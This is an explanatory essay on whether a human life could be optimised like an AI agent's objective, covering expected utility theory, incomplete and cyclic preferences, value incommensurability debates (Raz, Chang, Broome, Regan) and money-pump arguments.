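# Full optimisation and perfect direction of human choices, compared with artificial agents

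## What it means to optimise a machine or a human life

To optimise is to search for the option that scores highest on a given objective and take it. Engineers build machines that do this for many jobs, such as finding routes, scheduling freight and playing chess. Economists and philosophers have often described rational people in much the same terms. This raises the question of whether a person could make every choice in life this way, and whether such a life would be good.

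The idea of optimisation is much older than the computer. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces it to Aristotle, who wrote that people deliberate about means and take the end as given. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, saying that people should act so that the outcome has the highest value on average. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with an inner quantity, utility, in the eighteenth century, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from axioms about preference. When AI emerged in the 1940s and 1950s, its researchers needed a notion of intelligence, and this one prevailed over attempts to copy human thinking. The machines' design therefore came from a theory about people, and asking whether people should live like the machines means applying that theory to people again.

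### Options, preferences and utility

An artificial agent is a machine that selects actions in pursuit of an objective. Russell defines an agent more loosely as anything that perceives and acts, which includes thermostats. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), "agent" usually means an individual person who can deliberate. Both kinds of agent face options, which are the things they could choose.

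A preference ordering ranks those options using a single relation, "at least as preferable as". If the relation holds between two options in both directions, the agent is indifferent between them; if it holds in only one direction, the agent strictly prefers one. The ordering is complete when every pair of options falls under one of these cases, but a real person's ordering may well be incomplete.

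A utility function assigns one number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Such a function exists only if the preferences meet certain axioms, including completeness. Someone who maximises utility in this sense picks whatever they rank highest. They need not be selfish or seek pleasure, although Bentham and Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. If someone would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners, their utility function assigns a higher number to giving.

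Few choices lead to a known outcome, so an optimiser usually needs expected utility: the average of an option's possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For an act $A$ with possible outcomes $o$,

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of the outcome given the act and $U(o)$ is its utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example with an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, and leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Carrying it scores 5 and leaving it scores 4, so the walker should take it. Now change the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The outcomes stand in exactly the same order as before, yet leaving the umbrella scores 4.4 against 4, and the advice flips.

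A ranking of preferences is therefore not enough when outcomes are uncertain. The numbers also have to record how much more the agent prefers one thing to another. Frank Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, showed how to measure this. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until they find the lottery exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is at 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The end points are arbitrary, so the scale could equally run from 1 to 5, with Bangkok at 4. For the same reason, the numbers don't measure an absolute amount of anything, and on their own they can't be used to compare one person's gain with another's.

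### A route and a career

Suppose a route planner has two roads to choose from. The first takes 30 minutes for certain. The second takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and, if there is a jam, 60 minutes with probability 0.2. The designer has told the planner to make the expected travel time as short as possible, so utility here is just minutes with the sign reversed. The second road averages

$$0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 60 = 28$$

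minutes, and the planner takes it. A working planner has to find its candidate roads before it can compare them. Russell puts GPS navigation under combinatorial search, where the hard part is exploring an enormous number of possible sequences quickly. But the comparison at the end is as simple as it looks.

The example is simple because the objective is measured in minutes. If the driver had a train to catch in 45 minutes, the designer could have set the planner to maximise the chance of arriving within that time. The first road would then score 1 and the second 0.8, so the planner would take the first. The roads and the odds are the same under both objectives, and nothing inside the planner could settle which objective was the right one to give it.

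The chemist and minister Joseph Priestley faced a career choice in the summer of 1772, when Lord Shelburne offered him a post. Priestley's letter *To Theophilus Lindsey, June or July 1772* sets out the terms. He would serve as librarian, oversee the education of Shelburne's sons and collect information on matters before Parliament. In return he would receive a handsome settlement for life, a house in town and another in the country, freedom to go on preaching, and time for his own pursuits, which were then going "uncommonly" well. He also thought he was doing no more good where he was than another man might, because his religious views made him unwelcome. He was inclined to accept, but he still wrote to ask a friend's advice. The terms were fairly clear, but he had no single quantity, like the planner's minutes, in which to measure a house, a sermon and an experiment on air.

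Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, describes a case even closer to the two roads. A pupil of his in occupied France could stay with his mother, who lived only for him, or try to reach England and join the Free French. Staying was sure to help her. Leaving served a far larger end but might achieve nothing, since he could get stuck in a Spanish camp or end up filling in forms in an office. As in the planner's problem, he had to choose between a smaller certain good and a larger uncertain one. He could have guessed at the probabilities, but he had no settled values for the outcomes to multiply them by. On Sartre's account, he was hesitating between two kinds of morality, one of personal devotion and one of wider scope, and each would have scored the outcomes differently.

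A decision theorist could fairly reply that the ranking comes first and the numbers only describe it, whereas the planner derives its ranking from the numbers. If the pupil could say which gambles between the two outcomes he would accept, he would have a utility function without finding a common unit, just as the holidaymaker did. The psychologist Barry Schwartz, on the podcast Clearer Thinking, describes choosing a restaurant with a spreadsheet of attributes, scores and likelihoods, where the last step is to push a button. The missing minutes do not rule out choosing a career the same way, but they do mean that the person has to supply the ranking and that nobody can look it up for him.

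Most of the work in optimising a human life may be deciding on the objective. In *The Problem of Thinking Too Much*, the statistician Persi Diaconis (2003) recalls wearing out his friends by talking about whether to leave Stanford for Harvard. One of them pointed out that he was a leading decision theorist and suggested that he list the costs and benefits and roughly calculate his expected utility. "Come on, Sandy, this is serious," he replied. People tell the story as a joke against decision theory, but Diaconis adds that he should probably have taken the advice, if only because the list would have shown him what he really wanted. Used this way, the calculation helps a person find the objective, whereas the planner's calculation started with one.

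### Where the objective comes from

The two examples differ in where the objective comes from. A machine's designer sets its objective, which Russell calls the standard model of AI: "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest." The objective may be a quantity to minimise, a goal to reach or a series of rewards to add up, but it always comes from outside the machine and exists before the machine starts. Sartre drew the same contrast between a paper-knife and a person. The craftsman knows what the knife is for before making it, whereas a person, in Sartre's view, exists first and settles what he is for by living.

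People partly discover their ends, partly revise them, and partly make them by acting, a milder claim than Sartre's that there is no human nature at all. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* notes that some people who were lukewarm about having children come to value their child above almost everything. It also cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the country they move to. Changing career can also change what a person values. *How people make life's biggest decisions*, by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development (2025), counts quitting a job among the choices that reshape a person in unpredictable and often irreversible ways.

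The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that this put such choices beyond decision theory. In *Big Decisions* (2017) she compares the theory to Newton's physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. According to a post from Oxford University Press (2021), her reason is that people can weigh costs and benefits only with their current beliefs and desires, which the choice will change. A route planner does not have this problem, because taking the second road does not change the criteria it uses to compare routes.

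The contrast between people and machines is less sharp than the paper-knife example suggests. Many human choices have a fixed end, and someone hurrying to catch a train is much like the planner for that half hour. Machines, meanwhile, do not always end up with the objective their designer wrote down. Reinforcement learning, the main technique for training AI agents, states an objective explicitly by scoring an agent's actions with a numerical reward. Yet *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training as an advance still to be made. Russell wants to drop the fixed objective and build machines that start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from what people do. Even then, a designer has stipulated that the machine should serve human preferences.

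### Do people maximise, should they, and should machines?

The sentence "rational agents maximise utility" can mean that people do maximise utility, that they ought to, or that engineers should build machines that do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates the claim about how people behave from the standard of rationality, and lists the design of AI systems under that standard. The claim about design is worth separating too, because the three claims need different evidence.

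Expected utility theory makes wrong predictions about many real decisions. This counts against it as a description of how people choose, but doesn't settle whether they would do better to follow it. Some economists make the description nearly empty by defining preference as whatever a person chooses. A person faced with two options must end up doing something, so under this definition people automatically satisfy completeness, the requirement that they can rank any two options.

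According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality is that people ought to maximise expected utility, though it faces challenges from infinite values, incommensurable goods (those that share no common numerical scale), imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Because the theory is instrumental, it concerns how well a person's choices fit their preferences and beliefs, not whether those preferences are good, so a person could maximise expected utility perfectly and still want terrible things.

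The claim about machines concerns engineering and safety, and someone can accept or reject it independently of the other two. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, for example, Russell calls it reasonable to define human intelligence as acting to achieve one's objectives, because people are entitled to pursue their own. He argues that machines have no such entitlement, so applying the same definition to them was a mistake. Someone else might think maximising is a poor way for a person to live and still want a chess program to do nothing else.

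In practice, the three claims get mixed. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 87% used utility maximisation in their technical framework, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 79% did not define values. The first figure probably overstates how common maximisation is across AI research, because the sample came from papers citing four well-known works, most of which are about training models on human feedback, a method with maximisation built into it. Smart and colleagues say that this result is unsurprising. The other two figures are more informative. A field can adopt maximisation as a tool for machines and also adopt a view of people that no one has argued for.

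### The parts of a directed life

A scheme for optimising a whole life needs six things. The first is an objective, which the life is scored on. The second is a reading, a way to get that objective from the person. *Human-Compatible AI*, by Gardels, quotes Russell as wanting machines to learn to predict which life each person would prefer. The third is a standpoint from which to judge the life as a whole, since the person may judge it differently at twenty and at sixty. The fourth is a search rule, which fixes how many options to look at and when to stop. The fifth is a director, who settles what the person does by advice that the person always follows, by command or by arranging the options. The sixth is a person who complies. A driver with a route planner has all six on a small scale, but hardly notices most of them because the objective is so narrow and the trip so short.

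Each part can fail by being incoherent, so that nothing could fill the role even in principle, or by being undesirable, so that something could fill it but people would be worse off. These failures are independent enough to need separate arguments, as the standpoint shows. A post on the Oxford University Press blog imagines the offer of a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when the buyer turns 80. The buyer loves Disney World now and, going by present tastes, would pay a good deal for the pass, but at 80 will probably care very little about it. Whether the pass has a single value to this buyer over a whole life is a question of coherence. Even if it does, and that value reflects the 80-year-old's tastes, it is still an open question whether a 30-year-old does well to live by it.

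## Whether one utility function can represent what a person values

Optimising a person's life requires an objective, and the obvious candidate is a utility function covering every possible outcome of that life. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly which conditions a person's preferences must meet for such a function to exist. Their proof is accepted, but there is disagreement about whether people's preferences, or the values behind them, meet those conditions.

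### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, so an outcome that is certain counts as a lottery with one entry. The preferences must satisfy four axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Continuity requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as attractive to them as B for certain. Independence requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to one with the same odds between B and C, whatever C is, because the two lotteries differ only in what happens when C does not come up.

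If someone's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function $u$ such that, for any lotteries $L$ and $M$,

$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_{o} p_L(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_{o} p_M(o)\,u(o),$$

where $\succsim$ means "at least as preferable as". The converse also holds, so a person who breaks any of the axioms has no such function. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*, lists the same four among the axioms of a later theorem, which derives the person's probabilities as well as the utilities.

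In the proof, we score each outcome the way we measured the holidaymaker's liking for Bangkok. Continuity guarantees that the person likes some gamble between the best and worst outcomes exactly as much as the outcome being scored. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single overall chance of the best outcome. The person prefers whichever lottery has the larger chance.

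All this assumes that, given any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose the holidaymaker prefers Bangkok to the gamble when the chance of Cardiff is below 0.6 and prefers the gamble when it is above 0.8, but between those values neither has a preference nor is indifferent. Then no single chance of Cardiff makes the gamble equal in value to Bangkok, so Bangkok has no single utility.

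The theorem applies only if a person's preferences satisfy its axioms, and it gives no reason to think that anyone's do. Duarte quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's view that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Aumann thought that none of them described real life accurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal.

### Several values and no common unit

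One reason to doubt completeness is value pluralism, the view that people have several basic values that do not reduce to a single one. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) explains that one value reduces to another if having the first is nothing more than having the second. Jeremy Bentham, by contrast with the pluralists, thought that every value was a quantity of pleasure, so for him the beauty of a painting would be nothing more than the pleasure of looking at it.

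Isaiah Berlin stressed that basic values conflict. Someone who learns that their spouse has been unfaithful gains knowledge but may lose happiness, and a judge cannot show full justice and full mercy to the same criminal. Berlin concluded that a political ideology built around one value would have to sacrifice the others. Bernard Williams was more concerned with regret. A person who rightly chooses the greater good can still reasonably regret losing the lesser one, because the gain does not replace it. Michael Stocker argued that even a single value can produce such conflicts, since the rush of good news and a long afternoon on the beach are both pleasures, but of very different kinds.

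Values with no common scale may still have an order, so none of this refutes completeness. The word "incommensurable" goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the diagonal of a square to its side, although the diagonal is longer. Similarly, a person who could rank every gamble involving friendship and money would have a utility function without needing a common unit for the two.

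The same point answers a worry about emotional life that Chang reports. If one unit measured the value of a child and of a beach holiday, a parent's attitudes to the two should differ only in degree. That would be a serious objection to a scale of value such as Bentham's. But a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents only which gambles a person would take, so it doesn't imply that the parent's feelings about the two are the same in kind.

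Some kinds of pluralism violate the continuity axiom, though not completeness. James Griffin calls it "trumping" when any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another. Chang's example is the use of one's limbs, even of a little finger, against eating chocolate. Someone who applied this ranking to gambles would prefer even the tiniest chance of saving the finger to a certain box of chocolates, so no gamble could exactly match the box, as continuity requires. Few people live like this, since anyone who crosses a busy road to buy chocolate accepts a small risk to their limbs.

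Chang also doubts that values have a fixed order of importance in the abstract. An emergency doctor could spend 20 hours a day saving lives, but works 16 and spends some of the other hours over good dinners. The doctor is not mistaken about whether life matters more than food, because arranging a working life well means balancing several things. So nobody could find the objective for a person's life by listing that person's values in order. They would need to know how the person ranks whole options, and the main argument against completeness is that some pairs of options have no ranking.

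### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and the natural thought is that they must then be equally good. The small improvement argument is meant to rule this out:

1. The law career is not better than the clarinet career, and the clarinet career is not better than the law career.
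2. An improved law career, with slightly higher pay, is better than the original law career.
3. The improved law career is not better than the clarinet career.
4. So the two original careers are not equally good.

If the two careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other, so a small rise in pay for law would make it the better choice. It does not, so none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) holds between the careers.

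The argument is valid if "better" is transitive, so it depends on its premises. The second premise is hard to reject. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, defend the general principle behind it, that one thing is better overall than another if it is better in one respect and at least as good in all the rest. The first and third premises are judgements about a difficult comparison, and a sceptic can say that the person doesn't know enough about the two careers. Chang answers this objection with a smaller example, which Goodman retells in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Someone who has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet has to pick the tastier. They find neither tastier than the other, and adding whipped cream improves the pie but still doesn't make it tastier than the sorbet. The chooser is the authority on how the desserts taste to them, which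 is all that matters in this choice, so it is hard to see what they could be ignorant of.

The argument was originally about preferences, not value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and in 1958 Duncan Luce presented a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In this form it bears directly on completeness. If a person prefers neither career, and a small rise in pay for one of them would not change that, the person has a preferential gap, which means they neither prefer one career nor are indifferent between the two.

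A person can prefer one option to another without valuing it more. Someone might prefer law on a whim, although neither career is better, and a person with enough whims like this would satisfy completeness. Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis of value allows for this, because he counts two options as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either of them. Such a person could have a utility function, but in the hard cases it would reflect their whims rather than their values. An optimiser would then maximise a function that could reasonably have been different.

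### Four readings of the argument

Raz concluded that the careers are incomparable, by which he meant that neither is better and they are not equally good. He also thought that some goods depend on people's refusing to compare them. Most people would be indignant if they were offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that people who put a price on companionship have made themselves incapable of it, though their lives may be fulfilling in other ways. He did not say that companionship is worth more than money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that incomparability is symmetric and this attitude is not. People who would not sell a friendship for money might well give money to gain one, which looks more like ranking friendship far above money than like having no ranking of the two.

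Chang's objection does not apply to the two careers, but there is a more general difficulty. If two careers are incomparable in every way that matters to the choice, it seems that nothing could justify choosing one over the other, and the person can only choose arbitrarily. Yet people who make hard choices often think they chose for good reasons.

Chang proposes parity, a fourth relation in which two options are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. Her argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot turn a comparable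 pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo. When two options are on a par, in her view, a person can create a reason for choosing one by committing to it.

Chang's argument moves through a series of small differences, so it resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that Chang's defence against this charge misses another way her argument could commit the same fallacy. If so, her premise about small differences is plausible for the same reason as the premise about grains, and is no more reliable. Her argument would then fail to establish parity, though parity might still exist.

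John Broome thinks the comparison between the two careers is vague, as the word "heap" is. He holds the clarinet career fixed and lines up possible law careers from worst to best. The clarinet career is better than the law careers at one end and worse than those at the other, with a zone in between. If Raz is right, it is false that any law career in this zone is better than the clarinet career, and false that any is worse. Broome thinks these claims are neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

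Broome argues for this from what he calls the collapsing principle. If it is false that the clarinet career is better than a certain law career, but not false that the law career is better, then by this principle it is true that the law career is better. The upper edge of Raz's zone should be blurred because "better" is a vague word, so there should be some law careers for which it is neither true nor false that they are better than the clarinet career. It is false that the clarinet career is better than any of these, since they are even better than the careers inside the zone. But then, by the collapsing principle, it is true that they are better than the clarinet career, and the edge is sharp after all. Raz's zone could therefore have only sharp edges, which a vague word does not allow, so Broome concludes that there is no such zone.

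Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, give a counterexample to the principle. A sculptor is partway through soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, but it is unsettled whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze. Broome's principle implies that the statue is definitely heavier, which contradicts this. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, also finds the principle dubious. The vagueness reading does not need the principle, however. Everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, and if vagueness explains the hard cases, there is no need to add incomparability or a fourth relation.

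Donald Regan goes further and rejects the first premise. He holds that if two things are described fully enough, either one is better or they are exactly equal in value, however hard it is to tell which. The choice between the pie and the sorbet is the obvious difficulty for his view, because the chooser seems to know everything relevant.

Dorr and colleagues also defend full comparability, but from the logic of ordinary speech. People readily infer from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's is better, which would be a bad inference if the papers could be incomparable. Their stronger argument starts from the principle that if one thing is good and another isn't, the first is better. In a series of clarinet careers that differ only in salary, each paying ten dollars less than the one before, there is a point at which one career is good and the next is not. By the reasoning of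 the small improvement argument, some law career should be incomparable with both. But if that law career is good, it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career, and if it isn't good, the higher-paid clarinet career is better than it, so either way it is comparable with one of them. A defender of incomparability could reply that no law career is incomparable with both careers at this particular line, but would have to say the same about the line between good and very good careers, and about every other line of that kind.

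Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) rejects these arguments and argues that values can be incomparable. Many people will also find it incredible that there is one correct way to weigh music against law. Dorr and colleagues reply that this is no more incredible than a single cent making the difference between a good career and one that is not good, which anyone who thinks vague words have sharp boundaries must already accept. They make a fair case that the small improvement argument proves less than it seems to. But they agree that it may be vague which career is better, so even on their view the person has no ranking to give an optimiser. The four readings differ less in what they imply for optimising a life than they do as theories of value. If Raz or Chang is right, the single function does not exist. If Broome is right, nothing picks it out from many others,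 and if Regan is right, it exists but may be impossible to find.

### A set of utility functions

A person who cannot compare some options can still have consistent preferences, and economists have worked out how to represent them. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's that does not assume the person can compare every pair of options. Aumann (1964) reported in a correction of the same title that one theorem was false as stated, but true if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order.

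Aumann's theory uses a single function that respects whatever preferences the person has, but a single function also ranks the pairs that the person leaves unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, use a set of functions instead. The person likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set:

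$$L \succsim M \iff EU_u(L) \ge EU_u(M) \text{ for every } u \text{ in the set}.$$

A set of utility functions can represent preferences that violate completeness, the axiom that a person can rank any two options. If the functions disagree about which of two options is better, the person does not rank them. Dubra and colleagues proved that such a set exists for preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms, under a technical condition on the range of prizes.

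Suppose the person choosing between the two careers cares about security and self-expression, each scored from 0 to 10. Law scores 8 for security and 4 for self-expression, and the clarinet scores 4 and 8. The improved law career scores 8.5 and 4. The person thinks the two values matter about equally but cannot be more exact. The weight $w$ on security could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on self-expression, and each weight gives one utility function.

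| Career | Scores | Total at $w = 0.4$ | Total at $w = 0.5$ | Total at $w = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8, 4 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Improved law | 8.5, 4 | 5.8 | 6.25 | 6.7 |
| Clarinet | 4, 8 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

Improved law scores higher than law by $0.5w$ at every weight, so the person prefers it. The clarinet scores higher than both law careers at a weight of 0.4 and lower than both at 0.6, so the person ranks it neither above nor below either of them. The premises of the small improvement argument therefore all hold without paradox. A large enough improvement would still lead the person to rank law above the clarinet. If law scored 10 for security, it would tie with the clarinet at 0.4 and win at every higher weight.

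A utility function with the middle weight, 0.5, respects every preference the person has but adds others. It ranks law and the clarinet equally and improved law above both, so the slightest rise in pay would decide the person's career, and this person has no such preference. Goodman notes that every application of machine learning needs an objective function that reduces the problem to one number, so a designer who trained a system on this person's behalf would be making the same addition. Whether machines could instead work with gaps in a person's preferences is a separate question.

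The table fits all four readings equally well. Raz could say that every weight in the range has equal standing, and that one career is better only if it is better at every weight. Broome could treat the weights as different ways of making the word "better" precise. At each weight, one career is at least as good as the other, so it is definitely true that one of them is at least as good, but not definite which. For Regan, one weight would be correct and the range would measure the person's ignorance of it. An optimiser that follows Regan should therefore try to narrow the range, whereas on Raz's view there may be nothing further to discover.

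The model also makes the optimiser's task easier by assuming that each value has its own numerical scale. Few people could say whether a career scores 8 or 7 for self-expression. If the scores were also ranges, more pairs would go unranked.

### The best option and an option that nothing beats

The person choosing between these careers has no highest-scoring option. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished an optimal option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a maximal option, which no alternative beats. The two coincide when preferences are complete. Sen calls choosing a maximal option "maximisation", a much weaker demand than maximising a utility function. None of the three careers is optimal, because neither improved law nor the clarinet is at least as good as the other. Those two are both maximal, but the original law career is not, because improved law beats it.

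On Sen's account, a person is justified in choosing either of the maximal options. Chang takes a less permissive general view of rational choice, on which a choice is correct because of some fact about how the options compare. An optimiser who interprets this strictly has to say that no choice between improved law and the clarinet is justified. Sen's weaker standard seems more sensible, because the person has to do something, and refusing both careers could easily be worse than either. It still rules out the original law career, and any other option that is worse than an available one.

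It may also allow too much. Suppose there is a fourth career, teaching music, which scores 5.9 on both values and therefore totals 5.9 at every weight. Teaching is maximal because no other career beats it across the whole range of weights: improved law totals only 5.8 at a weight of 0.4, and the clarinet only 5.6 at 0.6. Yet at every weight either improved law or the clarinet beats teaching, so teaching is never the best choice. Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows an option only if it is optimal by at least one of the considerations in play. This rule would exclude teaching, because improved law is best for security and the clarinet is best for self-expression. Someone who likes compromises may find Levi's rule too harsh. Someone who thinks that one weight is correct but unknown may also have a reason to choose teaching,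 because it avoids the low totals that improved law and the clarinet each have at one end of the range.

So "the optimal choice" can mean the best option only where a single best option exists. Elsewhere it has to mean an option that is not a mistake, and there may be several. A director could still tell the person which careers to avoid, but to name a single career, the director would have to make up the missing part of the ranking or leave that part to the person.

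### Cycles among one person's values

The several-utilities model gives up completeness and keeps transitivity. A person who instead insists on ranking every pair may violate transitivity. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May reported an experiment in which 62 college students chose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first partner was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. The third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen of the students preferred the first partner to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

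Careful students could have made these circular choices. The first partner is ahead of the second in intelligence and wealth, the second is ahead of the third in intelligence and looks, and the third is ahead of the first in looks and wealth. A student who always picked the partner ahead on two of the three counts would choose this way. Each count gives a consistent ranking by itself, and the circle comes from combining them. No utility function can represent these choices, because the first partner's number would have to be higher than the second's, the second's higher than the third's, and the third's higher than the first's.

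This is the paradox of majority voting, with values in place of voters. Kenneth Arrow had generalised the paradox in a theorem about groups, and in 1986 the economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied the theorem to a single divided person, taking Goethe's Faust as their model. Suppose we want a rule that turns a person's rankings by each value, whatever they are, into one complete and transitive overall ranking. If one option ranks above another on every value, it should rank above it overall. The overall ranking of two options should depend only on how they rank against each other on each value. No single value should always determine the overall ranking. With three or more options and at least two values, Arrow's theorem implies that no rule can meet all these conditions.

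The theorem assumes that each value supplies only a ranking. Cardinal scales, which also record how far apart the options are, can make a difference. Suppose the first partner scores 9 for intelligence, 2 for looks and 6 for wealth, the second scores 7, 9 and 1, and the third scores 5, 7 and 9. The totals are 17, 17 and 21, so the third partner wins and there is no circle. If a point of intelligence counts three times as much, the totals become 35, 31 and 31, and the first partner wins. The three scales don't determine which totals to use. Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds for cardinal scales unless their units are comparable, and pluralists say that some values lack comparable units.

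This is less hopeless for a single person than for a group, since people sometimes know how much beauty they would give up for a little more money. If they know it only roughly, they have a range of weights, as with the two careers, and they rank one option above another only if it comes out higher under every weight in the range. This avoids circular preferences and keeps any single value from determining the whole ranking, but it leaves some pairs unranked. It is a separate question whether people with circular or incomplete preferences are open to a money pump, a series of acceptable trades that leaves them with less than they could have kept.

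### Whether any behaviour fits some utility function

In one sense, some utility function fits whatever a person does. If a function assigns 1 to everything the person does and 0 to everything they could have done instead, every choice they make maximises it. A defender of utility functions might say that this makes the objections above irrelevant, but the same method would also produce a function for someone who chose by tossing coins.

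A person might choose a law career over a clarinet career on Monday, the clarinet career over a better law career on Tuesday, and the better law career over the original one on Wednesday. If each choice shows a strict preference, no utility function on the three careers fits. Someone defending a single utility function can make one fit by treating "law when offered on Monday" and "law when offered on Wednesday" as different outcomes with different utilities. Sometimes that is reasonable, because a choice can change what an option means to someone. But if every occasion creates new outcomes, the earlier choices imply nothing about what the person would choose on Thursday. The function can be written down only after the choices are made, so the person can't use it to decide.

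The ordinary use of utility functions is more ambitious, and it can go wrong. In Goodman's example, Alice cares only about tastiness and chooses apple pie over lemon sorbet. On the standard model, we can infer that she finds the pie at least as tasty as the sorbet. If she also prefers pie with whipped cream to plain pie, we can predict that she will choose the pie with cream over the sorbet. The inference fails if the pie and the sorbet are on a par, or if there is a gap in her preferences between them. She may have picked the pie only because she had to pick something, and next time she could take the sorbet, even over pie with cream, without having changed her mind.

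A utility function can guide a person's life only if it describes outcomes in advance, in terms that apply across occasions, so that some choices would count as mistakes. Such a function may well exist for large parts of life, such as journeys, savings and most shopping, where one option is usually better under any weighting the person would accept. For the choice between law and the clarinet, the person may have only a set of functions that rank the two differently.

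## Whether people without a utility function can be exploited

People with circular preferences, or with gaps in their preferences, have no utility function. The main argument that this is irrational is that someone could exploit them with a money pump, one acceptable trade at a time. If the argument works against gaps, a person who can't rank law and the clarinet ought to settle on a ranking, and an optimiser could use that ranking as its objective.

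### Three swaps at a dollar each

Johan Gustafsson (2022) opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a professor in 1955 who is considering three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A for the higher salary. Suppose the professor holds A and the dean charges $20 for each swap. The professor pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. The dean can then repeat the cycle.

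The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the same money pump with pennies and warns that this simple form has a serious flaw, because the professor treats every swap as if it were the last. If the dean knows what is coming and the professor does not, the loss may show only that the professor was badly informed. A professor who knows about all three offers can reason backwards from the end. They would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave them with A and three dollars poorer. They would rather stop at C, so they pay one dollar for C, which they prefer to A, and refuse the rest.

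Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz repaired the argument in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. In their version, the dean first asks for a dollar to go away. If the professor refuses, he offers B in exchange for A, and if they refuse again, he offers C in exchange for A. The professor knows they would take C at the last step, so they would take B at the second step to avoid ending up with C. Refusing to pay at the start would therefore leave them with B, and they would rather have A and be a dollar poorer. So they pay, although they could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three times. The pump is forcing, which means the professor's preferences require every step.

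This is a strong argument against circular preferences, such as those in Kenneth May's experiment, but it does not yet apply to a person whose preferences are merely incomplete.

### What the theorems prove

Writers on AI safety have often gone further and cited "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse for it than another it could have chosen. The philosopher Elliott Thornley checked these theorems and concluded, in *There are no coherence theorems*, that none of them proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the axioms to a utility function but does not cover losses. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain degrees of belief rather than preferences. The complete class theorem concerns both strategies and losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

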